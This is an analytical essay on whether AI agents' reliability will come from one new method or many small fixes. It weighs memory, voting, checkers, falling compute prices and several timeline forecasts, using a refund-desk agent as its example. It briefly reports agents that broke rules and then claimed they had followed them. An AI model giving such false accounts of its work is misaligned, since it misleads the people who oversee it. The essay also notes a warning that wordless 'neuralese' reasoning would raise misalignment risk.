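An agent can keep what it picks up in its context window from one day to the next. The software can save the keys and values and reload them the next morning, for as long as the shop pays for the storage. But keeping this record doesn't mean the agent has gained a lasting skill.

A standard language model computes the keys and values for a piece of text from that text and whatever came before it, and never updates them. If the agent trusts the order page on Monday and learns on Thursday that the page is wrong, Monday's entries still reflect the mistake, and the agent has to combine them with Thursday's correction again for every refund. This may be one reason agents in Asawa and colleagues' tests held on to mistaken early beliefs. A full record also contains all the agent's own errors, which made some models less accurate in the running-total experiment.

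Transformer compares today's models to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. The comparison fits an agent that searches its files. It fits less well when the whole record is in the agent's window, because examples there can improve its work on new cases, as Patel's rewritten paragraph improved the model's next suggestion. In-context learning gives an agent more than access to notes, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that the agent still gains much less than a clerk does in a year, mainly because it has trouble applying the text, which a longer window doesn't fix.

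Better training could narrow that gap without updating the weights after deployment. In a comment on Patel's essay, Greenblatt called it very plausible that better continual learning will build on in-context learning. He mentioned "neuralese" as one possibility, in which a model carries its reasoning forward as internal numbers instead of words. He warned that this would greatly increase the risk of misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

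Another approach is to have the model practise. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), a model works through five rounds of five tasks on each new text and writes down the skills it needs, which then go into the context window for later work. A refund agent could practise on the shop's policy this way before handling any refunds, although it would still start work with written instructions.

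## Can cheaper computation buy reliability?

A shop that can't teach its agent anything new can still spend more on computation for each refund. It can use a larger model, let the model reason for longer, have it attempt the refund several times, or use a second model to check the result. None of these needs a new idea, and all of them become cheaper as the price of computation falls. If spending alone made agents reliable, the number of causes behind their failures would matter much less, because companies could wait for prices to fall.

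### Larger models and longer reasoning

A model that uses all its weights for every token does roughly ten times as much computation as one with a tenth as many weights. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of recent benchmark progress went along with higher spending. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, scores at a fixed cost rose only about half as fast as scores overall. The gap was smaller in programming and mathematics, where the best models improved only 12% and 14% faster than models compared at constant cost. These are correlations between spending and average scores. In the Princeton tests, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones.

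Longer reasoning can make an agent much more reliable on a single task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes tests of a coding agent on five tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. One task was to fix a bug in an astronomy library. Working from the original bug report, the agent succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. But clearer instructions helped as much as the extra computation. Across ten better-structured descriptions of the same bug, the agent succeeded 99.6% of the time. On another task, it sometimes failed however the researchers described the problem. It almost always solved the other three tasks, so the evidence for longer reasoning comes mainly from one bug.

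According to Epoch AI, if a model can solve a task at all, using more computation per attempt is often more cost-effective than doing more reinforcement learning. Other tasks require further training, no matter how much computation the model uses per attempt.

### What voting can fix

Agent B, from the start of the report, fails at random on one refund in ten. The shop could have it decide each refund three times and go with the majority. The majority is right if all three attempts are right (0.9³, or 72.9%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%), for a total of 97.2%. With five attempts, the majority is right 99.1% of the time.

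Agent A fails every time on gift cards, so repeated attempts give the same result and voting changes nothing. Most real agents probably fall between A and B. The middle column of the table describes an agent that always fails on 5% of refunds and fails at random on 5.3% of its attempts at the rest, which also gives an average success rate of 90%.

| Attempts per refund | Agent B: all failures random | Half random, half systematic | Agent A: all failures systematic |
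| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% | 90% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 95.0% | 90% |

Nine attempts give Agent B two more nines of reliability. The mixed agent gets most of its improvement from the first three attempts and can never exceed 95%, however much the shop spends.

Voting can also make an agent worse. If an agent deciding whether to pay or refuse a certain kind of refund is correct only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent votes is correct 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%. When there are many possible answers, voting can help even if the agent is usually wrong, because the wrong answers may differ from one another and leave the right one as the most common.

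On long jobs, voting on each step can work much better than voting on the final result. If an agent makes every step's decision three times and takes the majority, its accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.97%, and its chance of completing a 100-step job rises from 37% to 97%, for three times the computation. If it instead does the whole job three times, there is only a 30% chance that at least two of the runs are right. The gain from step-by-step voting depends on each step's errors being random. The software also has to wait for the vote before making any payment, because otherwise it might refund the customer three times.

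### Do repeated attempts fail independently?

The shop can get a rough answer by running each refund twice. Agent B gets both attempts right on 81% of refunds if all the failures are random, and on 90% if they are all systematic. The mixed agent gets both right on about 85%. The closer the result is to 90%, the less voting can help.

In experiments on two language tests, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) found that single-call accuracy did not determine which settings gained most from voting across repeated calls. Some settings were guaranteed to gain, while in others the calls were so correlated that voting could add little. An operator therefore can't tell how much voting will help from the single-call success rate alone.

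### Adding a checker

Voting usually works only when the right answer is the most common one. With a checker that can recognise a right answer, the agent only has to produce it once. Suppose an agent solves a programming problem on one attempt in twenty. Voting would almost always choose a wrong program, but a perfect test would find a correct one within 50 attempts 92% of the time. A checker can therefore help with tasks that the agent usually gets wrong. If the agent always gets a task wrong, a checker can only reject every attempt and pass the task to a person.

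Few checkers are perfect, and their mistakes limit how much repeated attempts can improve reliability. Suppose a second model approves every correct refund and 20% of incorrect ones, and the agent keeps trying until it gets an approval. If the agent is right 90% of the time, 97.8% of approved refunds are correct (0.9 out of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), and allowing more attempts doesn't raise that figure. On hard cases that the agent gets right only 5% of the time, 21% of approved refunds are correct.

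Improving the agent can make a fixed checker less effective. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong answers pass the same checks more often, and recommends remeasuring a checker's error rate whenever the model changes.

Adding more judges may not help either. The Condorcet jury theorem implies that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, but only if its members judge independently and each is right more often than not. Language models often share blind spots, so their judgments are not independent. Suppose that for 30% of wrong refunds, each judge has a separate two-in-three chance of approving the refund, and that every judge rejects the rest. One judge would approve 20% of all wrong refunds, a majority of three would approve 22%, and the rate would approach 30% as the panel grew. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns of this effect.

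A different kind of evidence may help more than another model. At the refund desk, that could be the courier's record of whether a parcel arrived. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) notes that replacing one judge in a panel can change the verdict only when the others are closely split. An average over all cases hides the benefit in those close ones.

The way a panel combines its checks matters too. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) had a model check mathematical proofs several times. Taking the majority verdict barely improved the results, while a pessimistic rule, which gives more weight to a single objection, kept improving them as the number of checks grew. A single check often misses an error. If each check finds a flaw 30% of the time, a majority of five catches 16% of flawed proofs, but rejecting a proof after any one objection catches 83%. This rule also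 causes more false alarms. If each check wrongly objects to 5% of correct proofs, five checks would reject 23% of them. That might be acceptable for large payments but would annoy customers waiting for small ones.

Answers in programming and mathematics are relatively easy to check automatically, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a regular customer's late return deserves an exception. If each kind of work needs its own checker, using more computation to improve reliability will require the piecemeal work that the long-tail view predicts.

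### How fast is computation getting cheaper?

The cost of AI can mean the price of chips, memory, tokens or finished tasks, and these have moved at very different speeds.

Chips have improved steadily over the long run but unevenly from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys grew by 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%) from 2023 to the end of 2025, a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. Almost all the growth came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI found slower progress in earlier data, where a tenfold gain took about seven years for machine learning chips. Both series rely on chips' rated performance, which real software seldom reaches.

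Memory has become more expensive. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm TrendForce that contract prices for conventional DRAM, the main working memory in computers, rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025. TrendForce forecast a further 90–95% rise for the following quarter. According to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), prices then rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third. If the forecast was right, prices rose roughly sevenfold in a year.

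The average buyer probably paid less than this implies. DRAM makers' revenue grew less than fivefold over the same year, from $41.4 billion to about $192.6 billion, according to figures in Evertiq and 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Nearly half of purchases now fall under long-term contracts that cap the price, and TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to rise only 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026.

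AI is driving the memory shortage, which IT之家 attributes to larger models, longer context windows and the stored keys and values that long contexts need. Manufacturers have also given priority to the faster memory that sits beside AI chips, and even that is scarce. Nvidia is reportedly considering putting a third less of it on each of its future Rubin Ultra chips, which would let the same supply serve 50% more chips. Memory is only part of the cost of running a model, but the shortage would affect an agent that keeps a year of records in its context window more than one that votes on short refund requests.

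Token prices fell quickly at first. Epoch AI found that the price of a token at a given level of performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores, and found that the price of a token of constant quality fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Most of that fall came in a few months of 2025, when companies released cheap new models, and there was no clear fall from January to July 2026.

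The price of a completed task has fallen even faster, if answering a benchmark question counts as a task. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used, and found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute roughly a threefold yearly reduction to better algorithms and the rest to better hardware and competition. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate a thirteenfold yearly decline. In their main example, it took less than 18 months from early 2025 for the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond to fall from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

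### Why do the estimates disagree?

The estimates differ mainly because they follow different models. Suppose a company sells a model for $10 per million tokens all year and then releases a smaller one that is just as good for $1. An index that follows each model's own price shows no change, while an index of the cheapest way to reach that level of quality shows a tenfold fall. Zhu's first comparison is like the first kind of index and shows a fall of only 7% a year. His main index averages over all the models on sale, so it lies between the two. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each score.

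This doesn't account for the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the cheapest models above two levels of capability, and their token prices fell by 37% and 57% a year, compared with 80–90% for Gundlach and colleagues' benchmark costs. The two studies cover different periods, and Zhu's includes the flat first half of 2026. The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Roodman and Bye likewise found that the decline slowed from 75-fold a year just after a level of performance first appears to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

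The benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline in price. If developers train small models on questions like those in a test, the price of a given score falls faster than the price of equally good work. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks he could check. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but lowered his estimated decline from 40% a year to about 29%.

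The evidence is weakest for tasks that resemble office work. For repairing real software, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price falls 4.7-fold a year, but their interval is wide enough to include no fall at all. Zhu withdrew an earlier result on the price of completed tasks because the data were consistent with either a rise or a fall. He had only a single measurement, from mid-2026, of the number of tokens each model used, and had to apply it to earlier months.

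A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article objects that finished work costs more than the model's answer, because it also requires retries, checking, and a person to approve the result. The reader expects the total cost to fall much more slowly than the cost of the answer. This seems likely at the refund desk, since cheaper tokens don't lower the cost of a clerk's time.

### How long would a tenfold increase take to pay for itself?

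Nine attempts and a check cost about ten times as much as a single attempt. If the price of computation falls by the same factor r every year, ten times the computation will cost what one attempt costs today after ln(10)/ln(r) years.

| What gets cheaper | Yearly change | Time until ten times as much costs the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation on AI chips (Epoch AI) | 1.49 times as much per dollar | 5.8 years |
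| Tokens of constant quality (Zhu) | 40% cheaper | 4.5 years |
| A fixed benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 times cheaper | 12 to 17 months |
| A fixed benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 13 times cheaper | 11 months |

A reasonable range is therefore one to six years. The one-year estimate requires the shop to keep switching to cheaper models that do refunds as well as the old one, which an equal score on science questions doesn't guarantee. The six-year estimate assumes that chips keep improving at their recent pace. It leaves out further gains in software, which would shorten the time, and the rise in memory prices, which would lengthen it.

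Extra computation can be worth buying before its price falls. Suppose one attempt at a refund costs 5 cents and a wrong refund costs $40. Using ten times the computation adds 45 cents per refund. For the mixed agent, this would raise the success rate from 90% to 95% and save an average of $2 per refund in wrong refunds, so the shop should pay for it today. For Agent A, it would save nothing, so it wouldn't be worth buying at any price.

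The same may be true of longer work. Redwood Research estimates that running leading models on tasks at their 50% time horizon costs about 3% as much as paying a person. With ten times as much computation, the model would still cost only 30% as much. With a hundred times as much, it would cost three times as much as the person, but would become competitive in about five months at the fast rate or nearly three years at the slow one. But a simple majority vote doesn't help an agent that is right half the time, so the extra spending would be worthwhile only with a good checker.

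Companies may also spend the savings on something other than reliability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on benchmarks rose threefold to eighteenfold a year because leading models are larger and reason for longer, even though the cost of reaching any given score fell. Users who always switch to the most capable model can complete harder tasks, but not necessarily the old ones more reliably.

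### Which failures would the money reach?

Extra attempts would catch most of the refund agent's slips, such as a miscalculated discount or the wrong order number, as long as the agent usually gets that kind of refund right. Extra attempts might also make it less sensitive to wording. The software could rephrase the customer's message five ways and take the majority decision, which would work if most phrasings led to the right answer.

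Repeated attempts and a second model's review would not help with the birthday present returned two days late. The manager's instruction isn't in the agent's files, so all nine attempts would end in a polite refusal, and a second model reading the same policy would approve them. Extra computation could help more with split shipments. Nine agents that all trust the order page would all refuse the refund, but a checker that looks up each parcel with the courier would catch the mistake. However, someone has to know that the page is unreliable before building that checker, and it might then be simpler to tell the agent about the problem.

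In the earlier example, 60 of every 100 failures came from missing know-how and 40 from random slips. Voting would raise the success rate from 90% to at most 94%, compared with 96% from learning. Voting and learning address different failures, so a shop that wanted 99% would need both.

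## How does the answer change forecasts?

Suppose the owner of the online shop wants to know when the refund agent will be able to work alone. On the single-insight view, the date depends mostly on when somebody finds the missing method, while on the long-tail view it depends on how many gaps are left and how fast developers close them. Forecasters who hold different views can agree on the most likely date and still disagree about how uncertain it is.

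Suppose the insight has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, and an even chance of arriving within ten years. There is then a 10% chance that it arrives in the first 18 months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 33 years. Now suppose instead that developers must close 20 gaps one after another, taking an average of six months each. If the time for each gap varies randomly in the same way as the wait for the insight, the median wait is again about ten years, but there is an 80% chance that the work takes between 7 and 13 years. The range is narrower because long delays on some gaps tend to offset quick successes on others. It would be wider if one problem, such as a shortage of money, slowed the work on every gap at once.

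If reliability depends on a single insight, it could also stay almost flat for years and then rise quickly. Many separate improvements would produce steadier progress that forecasters can extrapolate, but the last gains would come slowly. If developers remove half the remaining failures every year, an agent takes 3.3 years to get from 90% to 99% reliability and another 3.3 years to reach 99.9%.

### How soon might the next big idea arrive?

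In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argued that human-level AI could be close enough to worry about even if language models can't reach it without a "new paradigm". Many people who think a new paradigm is necessary conclude that such AI is too far away to worry about. Alexander accepted their premise for the sake of argument and estimated the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, nine years before the essay, so by this rule the next idea of that size should take about nine more.

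Alexander also gives a 25% chance that it arrives within three years. His figures match a simple formula in which the chance of no such advance in the next x years is t/(t + x), where t is the number of years since the last one. The formula assumes that today is a random point in the gap between two advances. Nine years have passed since the last advance, so if the next were exactly three years away, today would be three-quarters of the way through a 12-year gap. The next advance comes within three years only if today falls in the last quarter of the gap, and the chance of that is 25%.

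The result depends heavily on which past advance the calculation starts from. Alexander lists neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He calculates from the transformer and from deep learning because sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models. The table applies the formula to four of these advances.

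| Last advance of the required size | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

Which row applies depends on how big the missing idea is, and nobody knows that. The formula also ignores how often big ideas came before the last one. If deep learning and the transformer are the only two advances of that size since 1967, such advances have come about once every 30 years, which implies a 10% chance of another within three years. Counting only from 2010 raises that to 17%. Alexander would reply that the field has far more researchers now. He accepts that the easiest ideas may be gone but thinks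 the extra researchers make up for that, and he expects the next advance sooner than Lindy's law predicts.

An idea as big as the transformer also might not fix reliability. Training models to reason was a big idea, but agents remained unreliable. If only one such idea in three would fix reliability, Alexander's 25% falls to about 8%. His argument is a good reply to people who think that needing an insight guarantees decades of safety. It is much less useful to the shop owner, because it gives a range of one to 81 years.

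### Did past gains come from a few large ideas?

Alexander's landmarks rest on the assumption that big ideas drive progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this for pre-training in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). By an earlier estimate, language models needed 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. To find the source of these savings, the team removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed.

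Most improvements made little difference. Few cut computation by half or more, and all together cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

Two changes mattered much more in large models than in small ones. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token after another. Over the range the team tested, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold. The other was Chinchilla, a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. When the team extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352, the new rule by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. Because these gains multiply, the team measures shares on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain counts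 as half of a hundredfold one. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two changes together for 88%.

This supports big ideas less strongly than it seems to. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation. They also leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which the team says could include better data and many small innovations. And the study measures how much compute pre-training takes, not reliability.

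Data may be the bigger omission. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares the improvements in models and in training text since GPT-2. On what they call a naive interpretation, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering, such as extracting and filtering web pages. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that most software progress came from data quality. Filtering web pages is more like the work the long-tail view describes than like inventing the transformer.

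Smooth progress can come from many small ideas or from one, so a smooth curve doesn't show which is responsible. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 study by Grace of chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical problem, which found that algorithms usually improved in small steps and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how one idea can produce a smooth curve too. In it, developers train the same kind of transformer with more computation every year, without any new ideas. Its efficiency improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

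Economist Robin Hanson and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a version of this question in 2008. Hanson expected AI to advance through many modest improvements by many teams, while Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could carry one project far ahead of the rest. The transformer fits Yudkowsky's view that progress comes from deep insights, but it didn't carry one project far ahead, because every major laboratory was soon using it.

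### Would a new method inherit today's scale?

ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. Alexander says that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that they wouldn't have to do so again because the data centres already exist. He also argues that companies have no reason to risk a new method while the old one still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already had, and then progress would continue from where it left off. If he is right, a forecaster can extrapolate the current trend even if a new insight is necessary.

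*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only while there is enough training computation to use them. In that case, a new method would help right away if the world already had the computation it needed, and otherwise only once more became available.

The history of the transformer suggests that owning the hardware isn't enough. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers took many years to work out how to scale it well. From 2020 they followed a rule that gave models too little data, until Chinchilla corrected it in 2022. The team also warns that an idea that works well at large scale may look modest or even harmful in a small test. A company may already have shelved the right idea because its first trial went badly. A method that learns on the job would also need experience of jobs, which data centres don't contain.

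Alexander's conclusion also depends on which trend continues. In the Princeton tests, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. If a new method only continued those trends, it would arrive without much delay, but the shop would still need a clerk to check the refunds.

### What did three forecasters expect in 2023?

In November 2023, three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on AI forecasts debated in writing when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs then done entirely remotely (Habryka, *AI Timelines*). Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median estimate of four years. Ajeya Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave 40.

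Much of the debate was about in-context learning. Cotra thought models were poor at it and not improving much. GPT-3 could translate from English to French after seeing a few examples, but it already knew both languages and had learned only that its task was to translate. People can run companies even though they evolved to hunt antelope. Cotra leaned against expecting AI to transfer skills that far within a decade, but she didn't think it needed to. Developers could train a model directly on AI research, and it could write lessons from its work into an external memory. She compared such a model to a grizzly bear, which catches salmon by instinct and doesn't need to be a good learner. Kokotajlo found the weakness plausible in the abstract, but he doubted it would delay the automation of AI research for long, because GPT-4 was already so good at programming.

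They had a similar disagreement about robustness. Cotra thought that fixing erratic behaviour on strange inputs would take larger models and a lot of tinkering, as it had with self-driving cars. Kokotajlo thought mistakes would be acceptable as long as the AI detected them and recovered.

Erdil was more worried about obstacles that nobody had listed. Hofstadter's law is the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo argued that it applies to plans, not trends, and treated it as a reason to add about three years. Erdil would normally multiply the whole estimate instead. He gave even odds that, 30 years later, he would think forecasts based on computation had captured most of what mattered. If they hadn't, he saw no clear path to such AI.

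Erdil's forecast combines both views. In the middle of his range, engineers remove odd weaknesses one after another and AI takes over work task by task, much as the long-tail view predicts. But he also gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175, which makes sense only if something important might be missing. He said his estimate would move closer to Cotra's if he saw an AI trained on some kinds of video game become decent at a completely different kind within about an hour.

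### How have those forecasts fared?

Measured AI capability has grown faster than Erdil expected. In his median scenario, AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and a single laboratory might have annual revenue of about $30 billion in ten years. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $40 billion.

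In a later exchange beneath the debate, apparently from early 2025, Erdil cut his estimate from 40 years to 30, which would mean about 2055. He didn't cut it further because he thought coherence over long contexts and the ability to act as an agent were improving only about as fast as he had expected. The refund agent most needs those two abilities. Erdil now works at Mechanize, which sells training environments, so he is doing the kind of engineering he predicted.

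Cotra said in the same exchange that her timelines had become substantially shorter. She had expected AI to take two to three years to master a set of agent tests she had helped fund, but it looked likely to take a year to 18 months. Everyday usefulness came more slowly than she expected. She had thought an assistant that booked flights and bought simple goods would arrive before agents that could do an hour of programming, but the programming agents came first. She later joined METR and made new forecasts in January 2026, including a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative.

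Her view of in-context learning has held up better. Agents now keep notes much as she suggested, yet the best system in the tests by Asawa and colleagues gained only a quarter of the possible improvement from experience. AI has still improved rapidly at programming, as she also predicted. Kokotajlo's hope that agents would notice and fix their mistakes has come partly true. Reasoning models stopped copying their own errors in the running-total experiment, but agents in the handbook tests broke rules and then reported that they had followed them.

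Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches people was still 2027 in early 2025. He expected AI that looked capable of automating AI research by the end of that year, and thought it might take another two years to do the work reliably. His dates have since moved both ways. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. This is a narrower target than doing 99% of remote jobs, so the date isn't directly comparable with his figure from 2023.

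Erdil and Cotra underestimated how fast AI would improve at difficult tasks that can be clearly scored. Kokotajlo has conceded that he underestimated how much tedious work it takes to turn such abilities into products.

### Adding up the gaps

A forecaster who holds the long-tail view can try to list the gaps and estimate how long each will take to close. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) did this in *Timelines Forecast* for *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote. They forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do any coding task its best engineer could do, but much faster and more cheaply. They started from the date when AI would roughly match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people up to eight hours. They then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, separated that AI from a superhuman coder. The last column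 gives the estimates of FutureSearch, a forecasting group.

| Gap (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests or feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
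| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums show the scale of the disagreement, but they aren't forecasts. Each gap could be far larger than its median but can't be smaller than zero, so the median time to close all the gaps is longer than the sum of their medians. For example, Lifland's median for working without feedback is 6 months, but his 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months implies an average of about 21. Lifland and Jurkovic ran simulations to account for this skew. They also assumed that AI would speed up its own development, which shortens the total time.

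A forecast based on a list of gaps will be too early if the list is incomplete. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that this happens regularly, because people have poor intuitions about what a job requires and discover new gaps only after closing the old ones. A reply in the same document argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal, but concedes that chess also once looked like a test of general intelligence. Lifland allows 5.5 months for gaps he hasn't thought of, about an eighth of his total, while FutureSearch allows about a fifth. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* adds that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

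If the gaps overlap, the forecast date will be too late. An agent that learns to handle month-long projects has probably also learned something about large codebases. Lifland and Jurkovic define each milestone as strictly harder than the one before and shrink the later gaps to account for what agents learn in closing the earlier ones, but the size of that adjustment is a guess. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the improvements overlapped so much that their combined effect was about a third of the product of their separate effects.

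Adding up the times also assumes that developers close the gaps one after another. Suppose the refund agent needs three months of work on gift cards, six on split shipments and 12 on fraud. One team would take 21 months, while three teams working at once would take 12. If the shop then discovered that the agent also mishandled foreign currencies, which took 15 months to fix, both estimates would be too low, and the total would depend on when someone noticed. On the single-insight view, separate estimates would be misleading, because one discovery could speed up every fix, or waiting for it could delay them all.

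Corrections have mostly moved this forecast later. In May 2025, Lifland's changes moved his median in the gap model from December 2028 to March 2030. A programming error found later had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way, making the median about nine months too early. Lifland's overall forecast was 2030 from the start, because he distrusted the model and added time for unknown problems.

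Some people expect reliability to take far longer if it requires many separate improvements, because AI might need records of millions of people doing every kind of job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow the automation of work but probably not stop it from accelerating.

### Measuring the speed-up instead

The same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, no longer relies on a list of gaps. It gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow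 from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The method accounts for omitted gaps because the measured uplift already reflects any weakness that slows engineers down, whether or not anyone has named it. But the starting uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study, which probably underestimated uplift, found between 1.04 and 1.2. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting value of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and a value of 1.04 gives spring 2030.

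The trend could also change if the last gaps are unlike the earlier ones. The group's full model has a setting for whether AI masters the remaining coding tasks at about the same time or leaves a long tail of tasks it can't do. One author suggests that poor judgment or misaligned behaviour could become the bottleneck even as technical skill grows. The model gave that author a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which the author reduced to 60%. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no pauses or new restrictions.

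The authors have also checked *AI 2027* against events and judge that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At 75% of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They are assessing their own work, and the overall figure depends on which measures they include. The early 2026 section on automated coding matched events well. They now consider the mid-2026 section, in which China concentrates its AI research in one national project, less accurate.

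### Have Patel's predictions come true?

Most of Patel's dated predictions are not due yet. He gave even odds that AI could learn white-collar jobs by 2032. His June 2025 essay also gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he allowed five to ten years for human-level continual learning, which would be between 2030 and 2035.

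Events so far fit Patel's expectation that partial versions of on-the-job learning would come first, such as Cursor's retrained coding model and agents that keep notes. Progress in 2026 has been slower than Sholto Douglas predicted, but Erdil would have expected that too, so it doesn't show that Patel is right about the cause. The tax prediction is a better test because doing the taxes requires reliability across many small, different steps. If AI can do them by 2028 but still can't learn on the job, Patel will have been right about the date but wrong that AI needed on-the-job learning to get there.
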